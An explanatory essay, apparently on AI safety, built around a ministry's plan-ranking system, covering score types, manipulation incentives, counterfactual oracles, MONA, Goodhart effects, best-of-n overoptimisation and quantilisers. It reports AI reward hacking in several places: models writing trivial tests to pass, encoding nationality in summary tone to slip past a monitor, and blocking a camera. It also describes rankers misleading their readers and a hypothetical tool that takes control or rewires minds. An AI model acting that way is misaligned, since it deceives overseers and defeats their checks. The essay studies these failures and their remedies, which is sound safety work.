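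A ranker of possible drug molecules would be near the mathematical end of that range, particularly if it scored only how tightly each molecule binds to a target. The ministry's ranker is much further along, because its plans work by changing what people do. The 2026 proofs make it less plausible that difficulty alone makes a search dangerous, which shifts attention to what the search is about. Two rankers with the same model and computing power could be far apart on the range if one scored molecules and the other scored plans for a country's future. The proofs do not establish how far along the range it is safe to go.

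## Step one: find out what the ranking scores

Two rankers can score the same million plans and show ten of them to the same committee, yet select for different things because they calculate the score differently. The committee can't tell from the list what a ranker selects for.

### Four kinds of score

Let x be a plan and V the number of deaths averted over the next five years. A *property score* depends only on the output itself:

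score(x) = f(x)

Lean gives a proof a score of this kind, with f equal to 1 if every step checks and 0 otherwise. For the plan ranker, f might be 1 if the plan's budget adds up and stays under the ministry's limit, which a clerk could check without knowing anything about the disease.

A *forecast score* is the predicted outcome if officials followed the plan in a situation that somebody has described:

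score(x) = E(V | s, do(x))

Here s is the described situation, and E is the average over everything that is possible under the ranker's model. The expression do(x), from the mathematics of causation, means that officials carry out plan x whether or not they would have chosen it.

An *approval score* is the predicted reaction of the reader:

score(x) = E(A | the committee reads x)

A could be a mark out of ten, or simply 1 if the committee adopts the plan and 0 if it doesn't.

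An *effect score* is the predicted outcome of showing a particular list L to this committee, here and now:

score(L) = E(V | do(show L))

The outcome pump selects in this way, except that it uses the real future instead of a prediction. If the list holds a single plan, and reading it affects only whether the committee adopts the plan, the effect score is the chance of adoption multiplied by the number of deaths the plan would prevent.

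Three invented plans show how much the scores can disagree:

| Plan | Deaths averted if officials follow it | Chance that the committee adopts it | Deaths averted, on average, by showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| B | 600 | 90% | 540 |
| C | 100 | 95% | 95 |

If all three are within budget, they get the same property score. The forecast score puts A first, the approval score puts C first, and the effect score puts B first.

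Suppose the ranker also writes the summaries, and leaving plan A's most unpopular feature out of its summary would raise its chance of adoption from 10% to 60%. The forecast score stays at 1,000, because officials would be following the same plan. The approval score rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The effect score rises from 100 to 600, which moves plan A ahead of plan B. A thorough search for the highest effect score would therefore choose the misleading summary.

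In *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, Stuart Armstrong (2012) took approval scoring to its extreme by imagining a superintelligent tool that rates its summaries by whether people in the future would agree that they were good. Depending on how the designers define agreement, the top plan might be to kill everyone, with the summary "cure all humans", or to turn the tool into an agent that rewires people's minds until they agree. One commenter used a bridge to distinguish forecast scores from effect scores. An AI that displays a list of bridge plans could be reporting the plans that would produce a sturdy bridge if people followed them, or it could be choosing its report so that a sturdy bridge gets built.

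### When influencing the reader raises the score

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a general method for finding out what a system would benefit from influencing. The method uses a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node stands for the system's decision, another for what the system maximises, called its utility, and the rest for other things in the world.

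Their definition of an *instrumental control incentive* uses a comparison. Take the best decision the system could make and work out its expected utility U. Then change one variable, X, to the value it would have had under some other decision d, and let everything else follow from the original decision. The system has an incentive to control X if the two results differ:

E(U with X as it would be under d) ≠ E(U)

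Strictly, this must hold for every optimal way of making the decision. The definition is about what raises the score, so it does not imply that the system wants anything.

The diagram also shows, without any numbers, whether an incentive to control X is possible. It is possible exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision to X and on from X to the utility. The smallest example has three nodes in a row: the list the ranker shows (the decision), the committee's opinion (X), and the score (the utility). Influencing the committee's opinion can therefore raise the score. If the designers remove the arrow from the opinion to the score and calculate the score directly from the list, the incentive disappears, even though the list still changes what the committee thinks.

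With a property score, a checker scores the text directly, and no reader's response affects the result. Designers can still make the score depend on a reader by accident. A commenter on Armstrong's essay proposed a system that proves theorems and gets a higher score for finishing sooner, with time measured in cycles of a simulated computer. If time were measured in real seconds, a faster machine would raise the score, and so would persuading someone to provide one.

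A forecast score leaves out the real committee's reaction to the list, but it does reflect the reactions of people in the described situation, such as a minister who might cancel the programme, so a plan that wins the minister over will score higher. Armstrong pointed out that a plan beginning with a series of murders could not come top, because people would stop it after the first few. For the same reason, the ranking favours plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. He also expected high rankings for plans that bring people back to the AI for more advice, since almost any plan works better with a superintelligence overseeing it.

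If the ranker is scored on approval or effects, the path from its ranking to its score runs directly through the committee. A ranker that maximises approval can score higher by misleading the committee into thinking plan C is wonderful, when it helps hardly anyone, whereas one that maximises effects can do so by talking the committee into plan A, which averts the most deaths. Some people might forgive the push towards plan A, but they would be relying on V to include everything they care about.

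Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams have limits. The diagrams show whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and they are only as accurate as the designers' knowledge of what causes what. They also leave out side effects, so a system may influence someone even when its diagram shows no incentive to do so.

The same paper describes a system that recommends posts and gets a reward for each click. Posts change the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system has an incentive to change opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it for predicted clicks instead, using a separate model of what the user would click on given their original opinions. That model has to leave out the effect of earlier posts, for example by learning how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone.

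The ministry could do something similar by training a model on the committee's past ratings, freezing it and using it to score plans. Changing the committee's tastes would then not raise a plan's score, but exploiting them still could, because the model would have learned the committee's errors of judgement along with its preferences. This is a serious weakness in the remedy, since models trained to win approval do sometimes mislead people.

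### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

A more radical remedy is to score the system's output only when nobody will read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, applied this to *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions. They assumed most oracles would try to gain control over the world through the content of their answers.

Their *counterfactual oracle* has a device that occasionally erases an answer before anyone sees it. The oracle earns a score only on those occasions. If e is 1 when the device erases the answer and 0 otherwise, then

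score = e × (how well the answer matches what happens)

When somebody reads the answer, e is 0, so the score is 0 whatever the reader does next. The oracle therefore does best by giving the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the risk of self-fulfilling predictions from an oracle whose designers reward it for giving the answer most likely to be right. If the oracle can choose its wording freely, it may choose words that make its prediction come true. For example, a forecast that a clinic will close could frighten off the staff and cause it to close. People who ask about future risks usually want a warning that turns out false because they acted on it.

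The counterfactual oracle can't simply replace the plan ranker, because when the device erases a list of plans, no official carries any of them out and there is no result to score. The oracle needs questions whose answers become known even if nobody reads its reply. In 2019 Armstrong ran a contest for good questions and reminded entrants that each one needed an automated way to check the answer. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best suggestions asked the oracle what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves.

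The ministry could ask which ten plans a panel of epidemiologists would recommend after a year of study. Usually officials would read the answer and skip the study. On the rare occasions when the device erased the answer, the panel would do the study and a program would compare the two lists. This removes the incentive to manipulate officials, but it also lowers the quality of the answers, because the oracle scores best by matching the panel, including its mistakes, and would get no credit for a plan the panel would never have thought of.

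*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the model that the system uses for planning. The ministry would then never lose an answer, but it would also never see what happens when an answer goes unread, so it would have to trust the model's predictions for that case.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design limits how much information the oracle can transmit. If officials write sixteen plans themselves and the oracle only names one, its answer carries four bits, which is too little for a persuasive argument. A ranker that writes its own plans and summaries can transmit far more.

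### Leaving one path out of the score

Some systems work among people who read their output, and designers want such a system to take account of these people without using them as a means to its objective. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what one wants for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. The paper's method scores an action only by the effects that do not pass through the delicate part, which it does by giving that part the value it would have had under some default action.

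Their simplest test has an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long way. When forced to act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way, because it responds to where the person is even though it has no reason to move them.

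A simulation of a recommender system was less encouraging. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, and the method slowed but did not stop the drift in those preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore add the condition that the delicate part must be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do it much harm. They know of no general way to prove stability.

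The ministry could treat the committee's beliefs about vaccination as delicate and take last year's list as the default. A summary would then earn no credit for changing those beliefs. But someone would have to estimate what the committee would have believed after seeing last year's list again, and nobody can observe that once the committee has read the new one. Experiments generally can't measure such effects beyond a single step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

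### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar later led a team at Google DeepMind that worked on systems acting over several steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) is about *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Some reward hacks need several steps that achieve little separately. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, makes a step more likely if it leads to high rewards later. It therefore reinforces early steps that make a later evaluation easier to exploit.

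MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. It reinforces each step only according to

reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. Later rewards don't influence earlier steps, so any long-term planning has to come through the overseer. In the causal diagram, the system has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but nothing later.

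The team tested this in three environments, giving MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model wrote one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested its code only on a list already in order, and the code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. Its reward was lower, but it did better on tests the researchers kept back.

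A property score such as whether code passes its tests depends on the tests as well as the code, and here the system wrote the tests. A ranker that can influence its own checker can raise its score without improving its output.

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer scored 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with MONA came close to this limit, while the model given ordinary training exceeded it without setting off the monitor.

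To find out how, the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while MONA's barely changed. The ordinarily trained model had been encoding nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor was not the cause, because the model still hid nationality in the tone during a run in which the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality.

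The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. In the version that trained a neural network, ordinary training produced this trick in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA produced the trick in 0.0% and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath (2026) calculated these rates in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using data the DeepMind team released. MONA also removed the trick from an agent that began training with it, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

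The team designed these small, artificial environments to bring out multi-step hacks. Another environment, in which agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training did not settle on the collusion the team expected.

The most important result for a ministry came from changing the approval in the loan task from the overseer's forecast to the measured result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the job. The hidden signals came back, because the model learned which tone would sway the frozen copy. Approval protects against this kind of hack only if it depends on whether the step looks sensible to the overseer in advance. If the ministry paid forecasters to predict how well each list would turn out, the forecasters might rate a slanted summary highly because they noticed that it works.

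MONA gives up some performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of such a move would not have rewarded it. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval is perfect, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval matches that expert's own prospects after each action, but real approval is worse than that. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think developers can still detect and fix most reward hacking.

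Heath tested approval supplied by an imperfect, learned model. The best run had no reward hacking, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. Heath also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back.

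MONA also doesn't prevent a hack that fits into a single step. A model can still flatter its reader, or write code that hard-codes the expected answers. For the plan ranker, a whole list is one step, even though a plan on that list may run for years. MONA would remove the incentive to write this year's list so that the committee is easier to persuade next year, but not the incentive to make this year's list look good to whoever approves it.

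### Telling the scores apart in a real system

The ministry can learn most by asking where the numbers in the training data came from. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) observed in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that different training methods can produce different diagrams. If a program computed the numbers from the text, the ranker has a property score. If the numbers came from simulations that impose each plan on a model of the country, it has a forecast score, and if they are the committee's marks, it has an approval score. Deaths recorded after the committee saw earlier lists suggest an effect score. The source of the numbers shows what the engineers rewarded, but the trained system may have learned a different objective.

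A score's label can also be misleading. Suppose the engineers say their ranker forecasts deaths, but they trained it on the results of earlier lists and included the summaries in its input. It may have learned that certain phrases come before a fall in deaths, because those phrases persuaded officials to adopt good plans. A forecast of what a plan would do if officials followed it should need only the plan and the situation, not the summary.

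The loan experiment suggests a way to check. Engineers can take a plan from the logs, change one thing and score it again. Two particularly useful changes are rewriting the summary more persuasively without altering the plan, and making the vaccine less effective in the ranker's data without altering anything the committee would see.

| Score | More persuasive summary | Less effective vaccine |
|---|---|---|
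| Property (budget) | no change | no change |
| Forecast | no change | falls |
| Approval | rises | no change |
| Effect | rises | falls |

Real systems often combine several scores, so the results will be less clear than this. A score that doesn't change has passed only for the changes the engineers tried, so they should vary the wording of the summary as well as its reader. If the score came from a frozen model of the committee, replacing all the committee's members wouldn't change it, but improving the summary would.

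Logs from successive versions of the ranker provide another check. The DeepMind team had held back some good tests, so it could see that highly rewarded code was bad. The ministry has no such tests, but it can ask outside epidemiologists to estimate how many deaths a sample of the top plans would avert, without showing them the ranker's summaries. If the committee adopts more plans with each version while these estimates stay flat, the ranker has probably been getting better at winning approval. Someone would have to read the lists to rule out an innocent reason, such as the ranker learning to leave out plans that the ministry has no legal power to adopt.

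## Step two: measure how strongly the ranking selects

Choosing the top-ranked plan can do harm even if the ranker is a simple formula with nothing like an agent inside it. Suppose the ministry's ranker forecasts how many deaths each plan would avert. Its forecasts are right on average, but each is off by a random amount. A plan is more likely to reach the top if the ranker has overestimated it, so the forecast for the top plan is usually too high. Economists call this the winner's curse. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare it to an auction, where the highest bid usually comes from someone who thinks the item is worth more than it is.

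More people can die this way even if nobody misleads the ministry. If it replaces a programme that averts 1,900 deaths with one that is predicted to avert 2,400 but averts only 1,700, then 200 more people die.

The forecast is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the ministry wants. A *Goodhart effect* is the failure of a proxy to track what people want once they use it to select options. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) points out that several different failures go by this name. How bad they get depends partly on the quality of the score and partly on how strongly the ranking selects.

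### Bits and nats

*Selection strength* measures how small a share of the options survives the ranking. A ranker that picks one of N equally likely options has a selection strength of log2 N bits, where each bit halves the options. The plan ranker keeps ten plans out of a million, or one in 100,000, so its selection strength is 16.6 bits. If the committee then picks one of the ten, it adds at most 3.3 bits.

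Systems that write text usually have no fixed list of options. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model independently writes n answers to the same question, a second model scores them, and the system outputs the one with the highest score. Researchers measure how far this moves the output from the *base distribution*, the distribution of answers the model gives without selection. They calculate how many times more likely selection makes each answer, take the natural logarithm, and average the results over the selected answers. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

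For best-of-n, the divergence has a simple formula. Let u be the share of base answers that score lower than a given answer, so that u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the base. The winner's u has density n × u^(n−1), because any of the n answers can win and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. For the winner, ln u averages −1/n, so

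KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula is exact if no two answers get the same score, and an upper limit if some of them tie.

| Candidates | One of N equally likely options | Best-of-n | Best-of-n, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 5.9 nats | 8.5 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | 12.8 nats | 18.5 bits |

Both measures suit a ranker that compares random drafts. Demski thought Yudkowsky's 2008 measure still made sense, but not the picture of optimisation as random search behind it. A program that starts from a promising plan and keeps improving it can reach plans that a million random drafts would never include. For such a program, log2 of the number of plans it examined underestimates how strongly it selects.

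### How much of the top score is real

Let V be a plan's true value and X the error in its score. Suppose the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The score V + X then has variance 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The largest of a million draws from a normal distribution is on average 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score among a million plans averages about 4.86 × √2, or 6.9. Value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each makes up half of the top score, and the top plan's true value is only about 3.4.

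Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent normal errors. With both means at 0, it is

expected true value = score × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If the average plan would avert 1,000 deaths and one unit stands for 200 deaths, the top plan is estimated to avert about 2,400 deaths but would avert about 1,700. These figures come from the example of the switch to a worse programme.

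More selection still helps in this model. The best of a thousand plans scores about 4.6, of which 2.3 is true value, so looking at a million plans instead of a thousand adds more than one unit of true value and an equal amount of error. Better scoring also helps. If the ministry cut the error variance to a quarter of its current level, the best of a million plans would have a true value of about 4.35, which would be 80% of its score.

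Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect *regressional Goodhart*. It is the mildest kind, because the top plan still has the highest expected value and the committee can correct for the effect by moving every forecast towards the average. If the forecast errors and the plans' true values have equal variance, the committee should halve each forecast's distance from the average.

### Errors with long tails

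The shape of the error distribution matters a lot. In a normal distribution, an error of ten standard deviations practically never occurs. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, huge errors are still rare, but much more likely than in a normal one. Formally, as x grows, the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

Suppose the true values are still normal, but the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for every x from 1 upwards. Among a million plans, the largest error will typically be around 1,000, while the largest true value will still be about 5. The top plan is then the one the ranker has overrated most, and on average it is no better than a plan drawn at random.

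Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of this. They considered the average true value of the options whose score exceeds a threshold t:

E(V | V + X ≥ t)

Suppose the errors are independent of the true values. If the errors are heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and the true values have a sufficiently lighter tail, this average falls back to E(V), the average with no selection, as t rises. If the errors instead have very light tails and there is no limit to how good an option can be, the average true value rises without limit.

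Kwa and his co-authors call the first result "catastrophic Goodhart", but they prove only that strong selection ends up gaining nothing. The ministry would get an ordinary plan and believe it was an outstanding one. The plan would be worse than ordinary only if the error were linked to harm, which the assumption of independence excludes. They think this assumption probably fails in practice, and it could fail for the ministry if the ranker counted deaths from only one disease. A plan that moved every nurse in the country to that disease would then get a high score by doing harm elsewhere.

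They also tested two models that score text, using 30,000 random strings and 16,000 answers written by a language model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random strings. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but forecasts of deaths may well be different because they multiply uncertain quantities, such as how many people each patient meets, how often a meeting passes on the infection and how many people accept a vaccine. When errors multiply, they tend towards a lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed. The ministry could cap the score to prevent the catastrophic case, but any excellent plan above the cap would then tie with the miscalculated ones.

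### The best-of-n experiments of 2022

In the models with independent errors, strong selection was at worst useless. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that it could also undo the gains from weaker selection.

The team needed too many measurements to afford human ratings, so they replaced the human judges with a scoring model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A language model then wrote n answers to each question, a proxy picked the one it scored highest, and the gold model scored that answer.

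As n grew, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The team proposed this curve after looking at n up to 1,000, and then confirmed it with a run that went up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Since d is the square root of the divergence, the gain disappears when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. For instance, if a proxy works best at n = 32 (2.5 nats), then according to the curve, choosing the best of 60,000 answers is no better than taking the first one.

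Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because with them more selection always helps. Gao and colleagues attributed it mainly to *extremal Goodhart*, in which selection reaches options unlike any the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps. Similarly, a disease model fitted to programmes that vaccinated a tenth of a district each month could make wrong predictions about a plan to vaccinate everyone in a weekend.

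Proxies held up better when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

The team also trained the language model by reinforcement learning on the proxy's scores. This took far more nats than best-of-n to produce the same gain or loss, so a ministry can't use nats to compare rankers built by different methods. The experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, and a model stood in for human judges. Gao and colleagues did not think those models could deliberately manipulate a proxy, and they warned that the curve might not hold for models that could.

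### What more candidates do to an imperfect score

Best-of-n has since become a common way to get better answers by spending more computing power when the model runs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much it can lose compared with an ideal choice. Leaving out constants, the loss is at most

(rarity of good answers)/N + √(N × ε²)

where ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the model's usual answers. More candidates shrink the first term, because a good answer is more likely to be among them, but they increase the second. If true quality runs from 0 to 1 and the typical error is 0.01, the second term reaches 1 at N = 10,000, and from there on the formula guarantees nothing. The team also constructed cases in which the loss really does grow this way, although a scorer with well-behaved errors can do much better.

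Their experiments show how much the result depends on the scorer. They had a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, answer school mathematics problems and selected the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers to each. Compared with unselected answers, accuracy was 5.6% lower with the weakest of four scorers and 12% and 13% higher with the two strongest.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tried to prevent the fall by penalising unfamiliar answers. They trained a small network to predict the scorer's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so they subtracted its prediction error from the score. They compared three ways of selecting among up to 512 answers:

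| Percentage of answers correct | School mathematics: peak | School mathematics: best of 512 | Hard reasoning: peak | Hard reasoning: best of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On the hard reasoning problems, ignoring the score and choosing the most familiar answer worked best, so using the score made the results worse. But Yu and colleagues mostly used the scorer that had done worst in Huang's tests, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about better scorers. The remedy also has a drawback for the ministry, because penalising unfamiliar plans would push down good new ideas, and finding those is one of the main reasons to use a plan ranker.

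Khalaf and colleagues tune n by taking a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores and calculating the n at which true quality peaks. In their experiments, which used 12,600 answers to each question, this avoided the fall in true quality. When a proxy conflicted with true quality throughout, it was best not to select at all. The ministry could do the same with its outside epidemiologists' estimates, as long as these cover plans from throughout the list.

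The method relies on a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. The theorem can't hold for every relationship between score and quality. If plans work only when their scores lie between the 50th and 70th percentiles, or between the 99.99th and 99.999th, the top plan works 24% of the time for n = 2, 0.2% for n = 25, 68% for n = 20,000 and almost never for n = 1,000,000. Engineers who tested this ranker on a few thousand plans would see quality improving, with no warning that it collapses by a million. The ministry should test at the n it intends to use and have assessors check plans from the very top of the list.

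The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that developers need to work on both the score and the strength of selection. Selecting less strongly doesn't make an unreliable score reliable, and even a better score can fail if selection is strong enough.

### Errors on paper and errors in flight

In the series *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, David Manheim compared over-optimisation in selection and in control, using the example of designing and launching a rocket. While engineers compare designs on paper, the danger is that the model leaves something out, so the search may return a route that saves fuel but kills the crew by passing too close to the sun, or a hull with no room for people.

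Mistakes about cause and effect matter more during the flight, because nobody can go back and try again. They can also affect selection if the trials change the conditions, for example if test launches leave so much debris in orbit that later tests risk a collision.

Because the plan ranker selects plans before any are carried out, the ministry has time to score the top plans again with a second model, built by different people from different data. In the example with normal errors, a second model of the same quality would give the top plan about 3.4 on average, instead of 6.9, and the ministry could see from the gap that the first score was too high. If both models have the same flaw, such as leaving out other diseases, the second score will be too high as well.

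### Drawing from the top instead of taking the top

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to limit the harm even when nobody knows what is wrong with the score. Her *quantiliser*, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, ranks the options in a trusted base distribution and draws one at random from the top share q. The base could be the plans the ministry's own experts would write. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser would draw from the best-scoring 1% of those plans.

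Let D(a) be the chance of getting plan a from the base, and Q(a) the chance of getting it from the quantiliser. The plans in the top share together have probability q in the base. The quantiliser always draws from among them, so it has to multiply each of their chances by 1/q to make the total 1, and it gives every other plan a chance of 0. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, also covers a plan that lies across the boundary, and for every plan

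Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let h(a) be the harm plan a would do, with h(a) never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all plans gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D

The score doesn't appear in this bound, so it holds however bad the score is.

Suppose one in a million plans from the base would be catastrophic. With q = 0.01, the chance of drawing a catastrophic plan is at most 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000. Best-of-n has a similar bound with n in place of 1/q, because the density n × u^(n−1) is never more than n. For the best of a million, the bound is 1, so it doesn't limit the risk. A million drafts have a 63% chance of including at least one catastrophic plan, and if the score ranks such plans highest, that is also the chance of choosing one.

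This safety means accepting a somewhat worse plan on average. In the example with normal errors, a plan from the top 1% has an average true value of 1.9, compared with 3.4 for the best of a million, so the ministry would keep more than half of the gain. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score. If a method makes some plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base, it breaks the guarantee when all the harm lies in that plan.

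The committee's choice weakens the bound. If the ranker draws ten plans from the top 1%, the chance that the list contains a catastrophic plan is at most 10 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,000. The committee might pick that plan, so the ministry can rely only on the bound of 1 in 1,000.

### Where the guarantee runs out

A quantiliser is only as safe as its base. If the experts' plans cause an average of five deaths that nobody counts, the bound for q = 0.01 is 500 deaths. If an AI system writes the million plans, its plans are the base, and the ministry has to be willing to carry out one of them at random. A model that imitates human planners might meet this standard, but one that invents plans no human would write probably does not.

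Risk also adds up over repeated use. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per draw, a thousand draws could carry a total risk of up to 10%, and at ten thousand draws the bound reaches 100% and rules nothing out. Drawing each step of a plan separately is much worse, because q = 0.01 at each of ten steps could make a harmful sequence 100^10 times as likely as in the base. The ranker should therefore draw whole plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions with many steps, but this requires an assumption about how the costs of different steps are related.

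According to *When to use quantilization*, the method gives the best guarantee when a plan can turn out much worse than its score suggests but not much better. If the possible loss is small, as in a trial that can waste only its own budget, the ministry gets a better guarantee either by taking the top plan or by copying its experts. If hidden harms and hidden benefits are both unlimited, only copying the experts has a guarantee, because their plans may do harm that hidden benefits make up for, and a quantiliser could keep the harm and lose the benefits.

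Carey tested quantilisers on three computer games, using a misleading score and recordings of human players. In one game, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but was scored on leaning forward. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot leaned over and fell. Quantilisers beat reinforcement learning in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation of the human players only with the hopping robot, and only at q = 0.01. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation. The results support the claim that quantilisers avoid the worst failures, but are weak evidence that they improve much on their base.

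In a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, an author of a related proposal said that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem. This is a serious obstacle for an agent that must itself behave like a quantiliser. But if a ranker already has a scored list, it needs only a few lines of code to draw from the top 1%.

### Selection that happens before the ranker runs

Counting only the plans a ranker compares can miss much of the selection. Suppose engineers train a plan-writing model until its plans look exactly like the winners of best-of-1,000 sampling. The model then writes a thousand plans, and the ranker picks the best. Each plan is already equivalent to the best of a thousand original drafts, so the result is the same as picking the best of a million. A ministry that looked only at the final step would calculate 10 bits of selection when the true figure is almost 20.

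Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two ways to find good answers. In *direct optimisation*, a system searches for an answer each time it meets a problem, as a chess program searches through possible moves. In *amortised optimisation*, a system learns from many solved examples to go straight from problem to answer. Training takes a lot of computation, but this is spread over all the later answers, each of which takes little.

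A chess program that does not search during a game can still depend on selection done beforehand. Researchers have trained networks that play strong chess by looking at the position and naming a move, without trying out any continuations. They can train such a network on positions that a search program has already evaluated, so it learns from the results of a very large amount of selection. Counting only the moves the network compares during a game would therefore greatly underestimate the selection behind its choices.

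Engineers often combine the two methods. AlphaGo, for example, used learned judgements to decide which moves its search should examine. According to *Beren's “Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation”*, a commentary on Millidge's post, engineers can also use search to produce better training data for the learner. If they repeat this cycle, each round of selection builds on the last.

Methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers can also over-optimise, even though they use no separate scoring model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a curve Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. A plan ranker trained this way could over-optimise even if the ministry found no score to inspect.

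Millidge thought that amortised systems would probably be much safer. With enough computing power, a direct search can produce something completely unlike what it did before, whereas an amortised system mostly stays close to its training examples. If these contain nothing dangerous, more computing power should only make it imitate them more faithfully. This argument is good when the ranker learned from plans written by epidemiologists, but much weaker when it learned from the winners of an earlier search, because any errors that the search exploited are now in the examples.

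Training might also produce a learned optimiser that runs a direct search inside an apparently amortised system. Millidge considered this difficult for networks that process each input in a fixed number of steps, but he noted that a model could search over many steps by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Today's language models routinely write out long reasoning before they answer, so this limit is no longer very reassuring.

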